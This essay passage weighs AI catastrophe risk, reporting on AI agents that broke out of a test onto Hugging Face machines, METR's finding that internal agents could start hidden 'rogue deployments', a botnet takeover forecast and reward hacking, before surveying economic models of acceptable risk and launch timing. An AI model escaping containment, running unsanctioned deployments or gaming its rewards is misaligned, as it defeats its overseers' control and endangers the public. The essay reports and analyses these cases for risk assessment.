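Marcus is right that the attack is little evidence of how well those filters work. It is evidence about the other two layers of protection, containment and monitoring, and OpenAI's own timeline shows that both did badly. A firewall would have helped, but the people who failed to build one will also have to contain the next generation of models. Developers also use unreleased models for their own research, where a mistake in the setup has real consequences.

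AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it says it also did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Since the failure, it has started restricting access and adding live monitoring. This shows that people can repair safeguards after a failure if the failure is small enough to learn from.

Earlier in the year, METR looked for more direct evidence by studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

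### Could a swarm of agents take over the internet?

Amodei's most specific warning is about a botnet, a network of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely. On 12 September he wrote that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he did not predict that a swarm would do it.

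For this to happen, the agents would need to find usable flaws in many kinds of software. They already have some of this ability. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown security flaws in software that billions of people use.

They would also have to spread much further than they have so far. The OpenAI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, while the internet connects billions of devices. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about three- to eightfold over Amodei's forecast period, which doesn't look like enough on its own. But malicious code can copy itself, so infecting the millionth machine may take little more skill than infecting the thousandth, though defenders will also have better models.

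The botnet would then have to survive people's efforts to remove it. OpenAI's agents depended on OpenAI's own computers, and the company could turn them off once it knew what they were doing. A persistent botnet would need agents running somewhere their developer could not reach, or malicious code that kept working without them. METR's finding about rogue deployments suggests that agents might make a start on this, but not that they could hold out against a worldwide clean-up.

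A serious outbreak across many companies within a year therefore seems believable, but control of the entire internet goes well beyond what any incident has shown. The forecast will also be hard to score, because if September 2027 passes quietly, it could be that no swarm had the ability or that none used it. Tests in a sealed copy of many different networks would be more informative, especially if defenders were trying to remove the agents.

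Even if Amodei is right, damage of this size would be a disaster but not yet a catastrophe, though he expects the scale to keep growing as AI becomes more powerful. *'I told you so' will be too late*, a Financial Times column in The Irish Times, argues that a takeover of large parts of the internet would be bad enough without any fear of extinction. It also describes a middle course in which a survivable disaster finally leads to strict regulation, as thalidomide did for medicines in Britain. To expect irreversible damage, one must assume that no such warning comes in time or that people ignore it.

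### Readings that do not involve superintelligence

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, thinks many people have misdiagnosed the problem. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), he wrote that developers train models relentlessly on narrow measures such as user approval, completed tasks and test scores. Each round of training may add a skill while distorting the model's behaviour elsewhere. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and compares it to a car with an impressive engine whose steering and brakes don't work. He would use simpler measures and confine models to particular fields, such as legal work.

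This fits what OpenAI found about reward hacking in its own training. Acemoglu admits that nobody can confirm this suspicion, because the models are so opaque. He also sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control "if they are better trained and monitored". People who favour a slower pace could agree, since they doubt that developers will train and monitor models better at the present speed. Acemoglu himself compares AI to a car and suggests not driving it until it is roadworthy.

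In October Acemoglu returned to the subject on Twitter, and another economist, Joshua Gans (2026), replied in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. Acemoglu argued that people confuse intelligence with goal-driven, autonomous behaviour, which even plants and insects have. Gans replied that the danger is "super AND distorted intelligence". He said safety researchers have long worried about very capable systems pursuing badly specified goals, so Acemoglu's argument doesn't rule out their concern. An agent can also do harm without general wisdom if it is skilled enough to succeed at the wrong thing.

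Gans doesn't conclude that developers should slow down. He thinks that keeping AI within narrow limits would stifle experiment and leave it to a few people. He would prefer to deal with harms after they happen, as societies do with the distortions of human beings. This is a reasonable approach to most of what AI agents have done so far. It doesn't work for harms that leave nobody able to respond, and the catastrophe argument is only about harms of that kind.

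Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and caution limits its use in dangerous settings. They think the risk comes mainly from deploying AI, not developing it. They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from failures, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

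The incidents are awkward for one part of this view, because the agents did their damage during tests and training, before any hospital or bank had adopted them. Slow diffusion does not protect against a model that reaches the outside world from its developer's own machines. But a good answer is that better sandboxes, live monitoring and alert maintainers are ordinary engineering and vigilance, and in the AISI case they stopped the attack or could have stopped it sooner. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. The dispute between METR and Naam therefore matters for his argument too.

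### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave one of the few numerical estimates that autumn. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans at about 10%. Infobae doesn't give the exact question he was answering or the time frame his estimate covered.

Other assessments did not quantify the risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was far more worried about what comes next. He said that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, as Mowshowitz reported in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz himself thinks humanity could lose control during 2027, but probably won't.

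| Source of estimate | Date in 2026 | Outcome | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger | September | AI kills all humans, no time limit reported | about 10% |
| METR | November | Catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July | low |
| Christiano | November | AI takeover within 6–12 months | possible, no number reported |
| Mowshowitz | November | Loss of control, or a point of no return, during 2027 | realistic but unlikely |

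The estimates vary partly because people are answering different questions. Someone could consistently think that last July's models posed almost no risk of catastrophe and that the chance of extinction this century is 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to put probabilities on their predictions, so an average of published numbers would leave out some of the best-known sceptics.

Disagreements about each step also compound over a long argument. Suppose everyone accepts that the behaviour was real, which leaves four uncertain steps. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the previous ones hold, gets a 41% chance of catastrophe. At 50% each the chance is about 6%, and at 20% each it is below 0.2%. These figures cover only catastrophes that start with an agent acting without authorisation. Deliberate misuse, such as using AI to make a biological weapon, would add to the total.

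Experience so far does little to narrow the range of risk estimates. If the chance of catastrophe were 10% a year, there would still be a 73% chance of three years without one. At 0.1% a year, that chance would be 99.7%. Three years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower estimate only slightly, even though the higher one is a hundred times as large.

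## How much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for economic growth?

Some risk of disaster might be worth accepting if AI made everyone ten times richer, just as people accept a small risk of death whenever they drive to a better-paid job. Hubinger's figure, a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, sounds like a reason to stop. Economists have a standard way of working out how large a risk would be worth accepting.

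Utility here is a number for how good a person's life is in a given year. Expected utility is the average utility across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Most people would choose a certain $50,000 over a coin toss for $100,000 or nothing, although the average payout is the same, because the second $50,000 would improve their lives less than the first.

Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and they measure how quickly it sets in with a number called relative risk aversion. If risk aversion is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone when they become twice as rich. If it is 2, the dollar is worth a quarter as much, and if it is 3, an eighth. A value of 1 is also called log utility, because utility then rises with the logarithm of consumption.

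### The break-even rule

Suppose AI will either kill everyone at once, with probability p, or make everyone permanently richer. If being dead has a utility of zero, the gamble is worth taking only if

(1 − p) × utility with AI > utility without AI

which means that the highest acceptable risk is

1 − (utility without AI ÷ utility with AI).

To put numbers on this trade-off, we need to know how good life is now compared with being dead. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal the next year, the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a typical US estimate of about $250,000 for a year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it. If we set today's consumption at 1, today's utility is therefore about 6.

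With log utility, utility is 6 + log c, where c is consumption. A tenfold rise in consumption, from 1 to 10, raises utility from 6 to 8.3, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%. With risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. It rises only to 6.9, so the limit is 13%. With risk aversion of 3, utility is 6.5 − 1/(2c²), and the limit is about 8%.

| Rise in consumption | Log utility | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
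| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 100 times | 43% | 14.2% | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | any risk short of certainty | 14.3% | 7.7% |

The last two columns barely change after the tenfold rise. With risk aversion of 2, utility starts at 6 and can never exceed 7, however rich people become, and a tenfold rise already brings it to 6.9. The acceptable risk therefore cannot exceed 1 in 7. With risk aversion of 3, it cannot exceed 1 in 13.

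The rule also applies to catastrophes that leave survivors. The 13% limit would rise to 23% if they lived at half of today's utility, and would fall if they lived in a state worse than death.

### How long would you leave it running?

Jones uses two models. In the first, society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year makes people 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure he says he made up. At the start, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1% chance of extinction is like losing 6% of consumption. People gain 10%, so running the AI for another year is worth the risk. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and they should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times their consumption.

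With log utility, people should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer if they survive but carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never switch the AI on in either case, because the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption and growth adds only 10%. Nobody knows the annual risk, and with log utility, doubling it from 1% to 2% changes the best choice from running the AI for 40 years to not running it at all.

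The second model has a one-off risk, like the worked example, but consumption grows by 2% a year even without AI. If AI raises growth to 10%, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% with risk aversion of 2, and 1.9% with risk aversion of 3. Infinite wealth on the first day would raise these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%. The limits are lower than in the table because people would have become much richer without AI, though more slowly.

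Log utility, which corresponds to a relative risk aversion coefficient of 1, implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing, and much of the economic literature uses coefficients above 1. At those values, greater wealth alone generally doesn't justify a 10% risk of extinction.

### Longer lives change the answer

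Jones also supposes that, besides raising incomes, AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, so that life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% with risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with risk aversion of 3.

This is because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra dollars do. In a simple case where the future isn't discounted, a population should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to double its lifespan. Hubinger's 10% would be well within that limit. Anyone who thinks that AI, and nothing else, will double lifespans therefore has a serious argument for accepting much more risk.

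Jones acknowledges that he treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, partly because it also prevents all later generations from existing. But giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. It falls towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but in one of Jones's examples it rises above 90% if AI also lengthens lives, because future people benefit from that too.

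The break-even rule compares building AI now with never building it. It leaves out the option of waiting, which is a more important omission for the pace of development. Jones points out that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and only then do a calculation like his. Building AI at a 5% risk might pass the test but still be a mistake if a short wait would halve the risk.

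### Why another model gives a limit of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at a much lower limit. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. They imagine an AI that can do every job better than people and takes over the important decisions. The economy grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75% if the AI is well aligned, and everyone dies if it isn't. With risk aversion of 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, they find that society should accept a risk of no more than 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, apparently a slip in converting to a percentage.) With log utility, the limit is 45%.

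Unlike Jones, they also consider disasters that come later. An AI might start out aligned, then do harm in circumstances nobody foresaw and resist correction. They would accept AI that was certain to cause extinction only if people had at least 196 years left. They would never accept AI if the danger kept growing as people consumed more.

Most of the difference from Jones comes from how much a year of life is worth in each model. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an average American on Jones's figures, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year, which nobody could live on.

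This matters a great deal once risk aversion is above 1. At 1.5, it makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, or some $17 million for the average American. Replacing 430 with Jones's figure of six, and changing nothing else in the model, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% figure therefore reflects an extremely high value of life and isn't a reliable estimate of what ordinary risk aversion implies.

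Growiec and Prettner acknowledge other limits. They use a single number for both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to shift consumption between years. Nobody knows whether that number also describes how people should feel about extinction, and they call this "uncharted territory". They also leave out deliberate misuse, which would make AI look worse, and medical gains, which would make it look better.

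Their most robust finding may be that society should pay a great deal for safety. Even with log utility, the case discussed here in which people are most willing to gamble, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because in a world growing by 30% a year, people would make up the loss in seven or eight years.

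### Fat tails

So far, each calculation has used a definite probability. For AI, nobody knows the probability, or how bad the worst outcomes would be. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that this kind of ignorance can matter more than anything else in the calculation.

The tail of a probability distribution covers extreme outcomes. A normal bell curve has a thin tail, which means outcomes become rare very quickly as they get more extreme. In a fat tail, their probability falls more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman showed that a thin tail becomes fat when people have to estimate its shape from limited data.

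Suppose economic growth follows a bell curve with a known average, but you have to estimate its spread from only five observations. If your estimate were exactly right, the chance of a result five standard deviations below average would be about 1 in 3.5 million. Allowing for error in that estimate raises the chance to about 1 in 500. More observations would help, but few catastrophes have happened, so people always know least about the catastrophic end of the curve.

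Weitzman combined this with diminishing marginal utility. The poorer a disaster leaves people, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them. As disasters get worse, this value grows exponentially, while their probability falls much more slowly. The expected value of setting aside one more unit for the future is then infinite, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means society should give up almost anything today for a little more security.

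He did not take the infinity literally, and put a floor under consumption based on how much a society values its own survival. With risk aversion of 2, the floor is 1% of current consumption for a society that values survival at 100 times its consumption, and 0.1% for one that values it at 1,000 times. This makes the answer finite, but it can still be enormous, and it depends on a number nobody knows.

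Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argued that Weitzman had shown less than he claimed. He pointed out that the theorem requires near-zero consumption to be infinitely bad and the tail to be very fat. To see how fat real tails are, he looked at falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. On a rough reading of his estimates, risk aversion would have to be at least 4 for the infinity to appear, which is higher than economists normally observe.

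The theorem can also fail if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Nordhaus used ancient ice cores to estimate that each doubling of carbon dioxide causes at most about 12°C of warming, which would remove the infinity. In *Fat-tailed uncertainty in the economics of catastrophic climate change*, Weitzman (2011) replied that other mathematical models would lead to similar conclusions.

Nordhaus is persuasive about the infinity. His historical data are less helpful for AI, because the countries in his sample could trade with the rest of the world while they recovered, and no historical record can include human extinction. He himself listed "robotic enslavement" among the exotic events that deserve attention.

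He also noticed that Weitzman's theorem does not include policy. A terrible outcome should affect a decision only if the decision changes how likely or how bad it is. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect how much we spend on asteroid defence. In the same way, the tail risk from AI is a reason to slow down only to the extent that slowing down reduces it.

### Do unknown odds call for extra caution?

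Many people dislike unknown odds more than known ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. An unknown probability can justify a lot of caution even for people who don't have this aversion.

Suppose you think the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 5%, which is well above the 1% or so you might be tempted to settle on. In expected-utility terms, a 5% risk you are unsure about is exactly as bad as a 5% risk you are certain of. Most of that 5% comes from the possibility that the pessimists are right, so an optimistic estimate lowers the average much less than people might expect.

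Unknown odds also make it valuable to learn more. With risk aversion of 3 and a tenfold rise in consumption, the limit was 7.6%, so accepting the average risk of 5% is the better choice if the decision has to be made today. But if a quick study could show whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, it is better to wait for the result, then go ahead at 0.1% and refuse at 10%. Waiting is worthwhile even for someone who doesn't dislike unknown odds, as long as the study would settle the question.

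Weitzman thought his theorem might make a separate principle of ambiguity aversion unnecessary. Adding one would also create a problem, because the benefits of AI are uncertain too. Someone who assumes the worst about extinction, but not about the diseases AI might have cured, applies the principle inconsistently.

There is a better case for extra caution about risks that hit everyone at once. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument that natural selection should make people more averse to such risks than to equally large individual risks, because a population can replace members who die separately but can't recover if they all die together.

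### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

A minute chance of catastrophe should not automatically outweigh everything else, however bad the catastrophe would be. Nordhaus imagines that deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay even when the chance of a strike is one in 10 followed by a million zeros. Nobody would pay on those odds, and a rule that required it would let anyone control our decisions by inventing a sufficiently horrible story.

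The break-even rule doesn't have this problem, because it treats death as very bad but not infinitely bad, so a tiny risk has only a tiny effect on the decision. On the figures used earlier, about a fortieth of a cent a year would compensate an average American for a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, but a 1% risk would require about $2,500 a year.

Most of the estimates at issue for AI are not tiny. Hubinger's, for example, is 10%. One doesn't need an exotic theory of vast losses to think that a risk of this size matters, just as one doesn't need such a theory to refuse to fly with an airline that crashes one plane in ten.

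But this reply depends on the risk estimates. Growiec and Prettner list figures from below 0.01% to above 95%, and a critic can say the high ones are guesses about something that has never happened. Someone who believes the risk is below 0.01% should go ahead under any of Jones's assumptions about wealth or longer lives, unless they give enormous weight to future generations. Such a person disagrees about the facts and need not be more reckless than people who want to slow down.

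### Whose risk is it?

These limits describe what a single decision-maker should accept on everyone's behalf, but people differ in how much they stand to gain. With risk aversion of 2, an average American should accept a risk of up to 13% for a tenfold rise in consumption. The limit is 26% for someone who consumes half as much and 6% for someone who consumes twice as much. Jones therefore expects poorer people to be more willing to accept the risk. A slowdown that suits rich countries might not suit poor ones, at least if poor countries would share in the gains.

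By the same logic, the wealthy people who run AI companies should be among the most cautious. But Growiec and Prettner say that the public appearances and careers of political leaders and AI executives suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, and that competition may force even leaders who are averse to that risk to gamble. Jones said in an interview with SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that developers recognise that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

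A company can also take more risk than society should without being reckless. Its owners would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, but when they weigh the risk, they need not count the deaths of billions of others. They also consider only the risk that their own company adds. Suppose ten companies each add a 1% chance of extinction, and the most society should accept is 7.6%. Each company's contribution is well below the limit, but together they create a risk of 9.6%.

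## Does delay cost more lives than it saves?

About 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the roughly 8 billion alive. If advanced AI would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would let 60 million people die. Extinction would kill all 8 billion. Counting only people now alive, the delay therefore saves more lives than it loses only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

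The threshold is slightly lower if the AI might kill everyone, because if it did, the people who die during the delay would have died anyway. At a 10% risk of extinction, Hubinger's figure, it is about 0.68 percentage points, so a year's delay is worth accepting if it removes about a fifteenth of the risk. At a 1% risk, the year would need to remove about three-quarters of it.

The assumption that AI would prevent every death is a strong one. The break-even depends on how many deaths the AI would prevent and how much extra life people would get. If it prevented one death in ten, the break-even would fall to 0.075 points. If it prevented every death but gave each person only ten more years, a year's delay would lose 600 million years of life. Extinction would lose about 320 billion, assuming people have 40 years left on average, so the break-even would be just under 0.2 points. A lag between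 building the AI and getting the cures wouldn't change these figures, since a year's delay would still push the cures back by a year.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, but his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case that long delays lead to more deaths. He expects that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse ageing if it were aligned.

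Bostrom rejects the common comparison between building such a system and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small but growing chance of dying each day. Surgery might kill them at once, but if it works they gain many healthy years. They might also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

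Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts people who might be born later. He leaves that view for future work.

His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that everyone's risk of dying falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

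(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means x must be below about 97%. This is the break-even rule from the economic models, with years of life in place of utility.

The 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 years left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said the model was meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below the limit, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable".

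Discounting also lowers the limit. At a rate of 3%, a year of life counts for about 3% less for each year one has to wait for it. On Bostrom's formula, 1,400 expected years are then worth about 33 years, and 40 are worth about 18, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 72%.

### How long should the patient wait?

In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Each year of safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, but some people die during that year before they can benefit from AI. The table, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the best waiting times without discounting.

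| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

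Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, while very fast progress favours a short wait because the work is soon done. Moderate progress favours the longest waits when the initial risk is high.

The rule behind the table is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, because a constant death rate of 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the threshold is about 19%, so people who start at 20% have only a few months to wait.

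The world's death rate is about 0.75%, not 2.5%, and it will rise only slowly as the people now alive grow older. Bostrom's simplification gets their average remaining lifespan right but has too many of them die early, so it overstates the lives lost to a short delay about threefold. If we put 0.75% into his formula, the threshold falls from 19% to 6%, and the best wait from a 20% starting risk rises from eight months to about 11 years. Allowing for the ageing of today's population would lower that to roughly a decade. The correction matters less if life after superintelligence is also much better. With a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good, it changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting about two years.

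Bostrom also considers that people may value extra years less when they already expect many. He notes that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan if losing meant immediate death. His main version of this model also discounts future years at 3% and assumes life after superintelligence is twice as good. With these settings, someone who expects 40 more years would toss the coin if winning brought an average of 1,400 years of the better life, but not for 1,400 years of ordinary life. Bostrom took the degree of caution from health economics, but many people would surely refuse both tosses. They should want to wait longer than his tables suggest.

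The risk that remains at launch is often large. In the version with discounting, a better life and diminishing value, people who start with a 50% risk and remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year should wait 8.4 years, then launch at a risk of about 21%. If safety work halves the remaining risk each year, they should launch at about 4%.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Researchers today have to study models that differ from the ones they are worried about. Once they have a system with general human-level abilities (AGI), they can test it directly and use it in their research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

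In his main example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then at 25% a year for another year, which together removes nearly half of it. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that. The best plan is often to wait about 16 months, until the fast progress ends, and then launch. Across his eight scenarios, people who face a 20% risk today should pause for between zero and 16 months, and those who face a 50% risk for between four months and four years.

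This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means that developers should build AGI quickly and then take care before launching it. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in ten years, the risk today is 20%, and safety work removes 5% of it each year until then. If developers could build AGI at once, it would be better under Bostrom's model to do so and then wait 16 months before launching it. The risk at launch would be about 10%, compared with 8% on the normal schedule, but people would get the benefits nine years earlier.

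The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, whose size Bostrom chose for illustration. It also depends on his models' assumption that the AI can cause extinction only at launch, which lets developers study a finished system for a year without adding to the danger. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) linked to the paper in February, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. That attack showed that an AI can reach the outside world before anyone decides to deploy it. If a much more capable system could do the same, hurrying to build it would bring forward some of the risk that the pause was meant to reduce.

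Bostrom also models a pause whose length depends on test results. The developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is, and tests it again each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. Testing makes the average launch later in some scenarios. In others it makes the launch earlier, because good results allow the developer to stop waiting, and in one case the average falls from 6.3 years to 4.2. He adds that this helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. The tests must also be informative, which is harder to achieve when models can recognise them.

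### When is a longer delay better?

Bostrom's case for moving fast gets much weaker if people can live longer without superintelligence. He imagines becoming confident that ordinary medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most people alive today could then expect to survive a 50-year delay, and their risk of dying during it would be lower than their current risk of dying during a ten-year delay.

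His tables show how much this matters. In one scenario, if AGI were available today with a 50% risk, the best pause would be 16 months. That would rise to about six years if the death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old anyway, and to 15 years if the discount rate were also 1.5% instead of 3%.

Limiting frontier development need not stop researchers from using existing or more specialised AI in medicine, which is an important point in favour of a slower pace. Delay would then cause only the deaths that those systems could not have prevented. Critics complained that Bostrom treats medical progress from such systems as a variation on his model without estimating how likely it is. He replied that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that progress has been slow so far. He also thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and saw this as another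 reason to pause late rather than early.

A long delay can also be best when the starting risk is high and safety work is slow but effective. At a 3% discount rate, the best wait is 29 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its value each year. If the risk stays at 50%, it is best not to launch at all.

People also differ in how much they value a very long life. If years beyond about 70 were worth little, the best delay would be much longer, because young people would have a lot to lose from an early launch and old people little to gain. Bostrom rejects the view that those years are worth little. He thinks people undervalue great age because it now comes with illness and loneliness, and he cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

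His own argument implies that people will disagree about timing even if they agree on the risks. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay. But people also care about each other, so a grandmother might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, and they might prefer an earlier launch to help her.

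### Why does Bostrom warn against bad pauses?

Nobody controls the launch date the way the single decision-maker in these models does, and Bostrom lists many ways an attempt to slow down could go wrong. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. If a pause exempts national security, research may move into military projects with less oversight. If hardware and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI may advance very suddenly once the pause ends.

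A short pause could also become permanent. Suppose the people who decide are usually healthy and middle-aged. Waiting carries little risk for them, so they postpone the launch by a few decades. By then, a new group of healthy middle-aged people is in charge, with the same reasons to wait. Meanwhile, the old and the sick keep dying. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries that it could happen under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

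He gives no probabilities for these failures, so we can't tell from his list whether a real pause would do more harm than good, though the list is a good reason to design one carefully. Several items, such as the danger of pausing too early, are objections to a badly timed pause of fixed length, and are weaker against a rule that ties the pace of development to evidence of safety. He accepts that such a rule might be better than an outright ban in theory, but doubts that governments could specify sensible criteria precisely enough.

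### Do future generations count?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to the focus on people alive today. He finds this focus especially surprising from Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the long-term future matters enormously. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that cutting the risk of human extinction, or of a similar permanent disaster, by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. By that estimate, cutting the risk by even less than that would outweigh the 60 million deaths during a year's delay.

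But people who count future generations still have a reason not to wait forever. Something else could wipe out humanity first, and a safe superintelligence might have prevented it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against such dangers. On this approach, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than the chance that another disaster ends humanity during that year. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Selfish people should accept more risk, since they would die of old age if they waited.

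How much safety a year's delay must provide differs greatly between the views. These figures assume that the risk of extinction from AI is already low, and the 0.1% in the last row is an invented example.

| What counts | Fall in AI extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
| --- | --- |
| Present lives only; AI would prevent every death | 0.75 points |
| Present lives only; AI would prevent one death in ten | 0.075 points |
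| Extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive; AI would prevent every death | 0.075 points |
| The future has the value Bostrom gave it in 2013; no other extinction risks | less than a millionth of a point |
| Only humanity's survival counts; other extinction risks are 0.1% a year and AI would remove them | 0.1 points |

Häggström suspects Bostrom of making a bold case for speed that he could disown, if challenged, by saying he had only worked out what one moral view implies. Bostrom gave a similar reply when other critics made similar complaints online. He would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but he thought it could be part of a more plausible view and that studying one part at a time was useful. He pointed out that his earlier papers had done the same for the impersonal view. He also argued that voters and governments give little weight to people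 who might live thousands of years from now, and relatively little even to living people in other countries.

His defence of the method is reasonable, and the paper's subtitle does refer to "existing people". But he concludes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, which is true only if future generations don't count for much. Governments' neglect of the distant future doesn't settle the matter either, since caring less about later generations is different from not caring whether there are any.

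Even modest concern for future generations makes a large difference to how long it is worth waiting. In Bostrom's model without discounting, with a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, someone who cares only about living people should wait eight months and launch at a risk of nearly 19%. Someone willing to give up 10% of the life expectancy this gives living people, to make humanity's survival more likely, could wait almost 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

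### Would people agree to the operation?

Häggström's other main objection is that people want more from life than a large number of healthy years. He thinks the average person would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and people facing a fatal illness might well answer differently. But most people care about things a count of life-years leaves out, such as whether their country, their language or their grandchildren will outlast them. As Häggström says, it is a kind of paternalism to reply that they would want the gamble if they thought more clearly.

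Häggström also notes that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. Unlike a heart patient deciding whether to have surgery, a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

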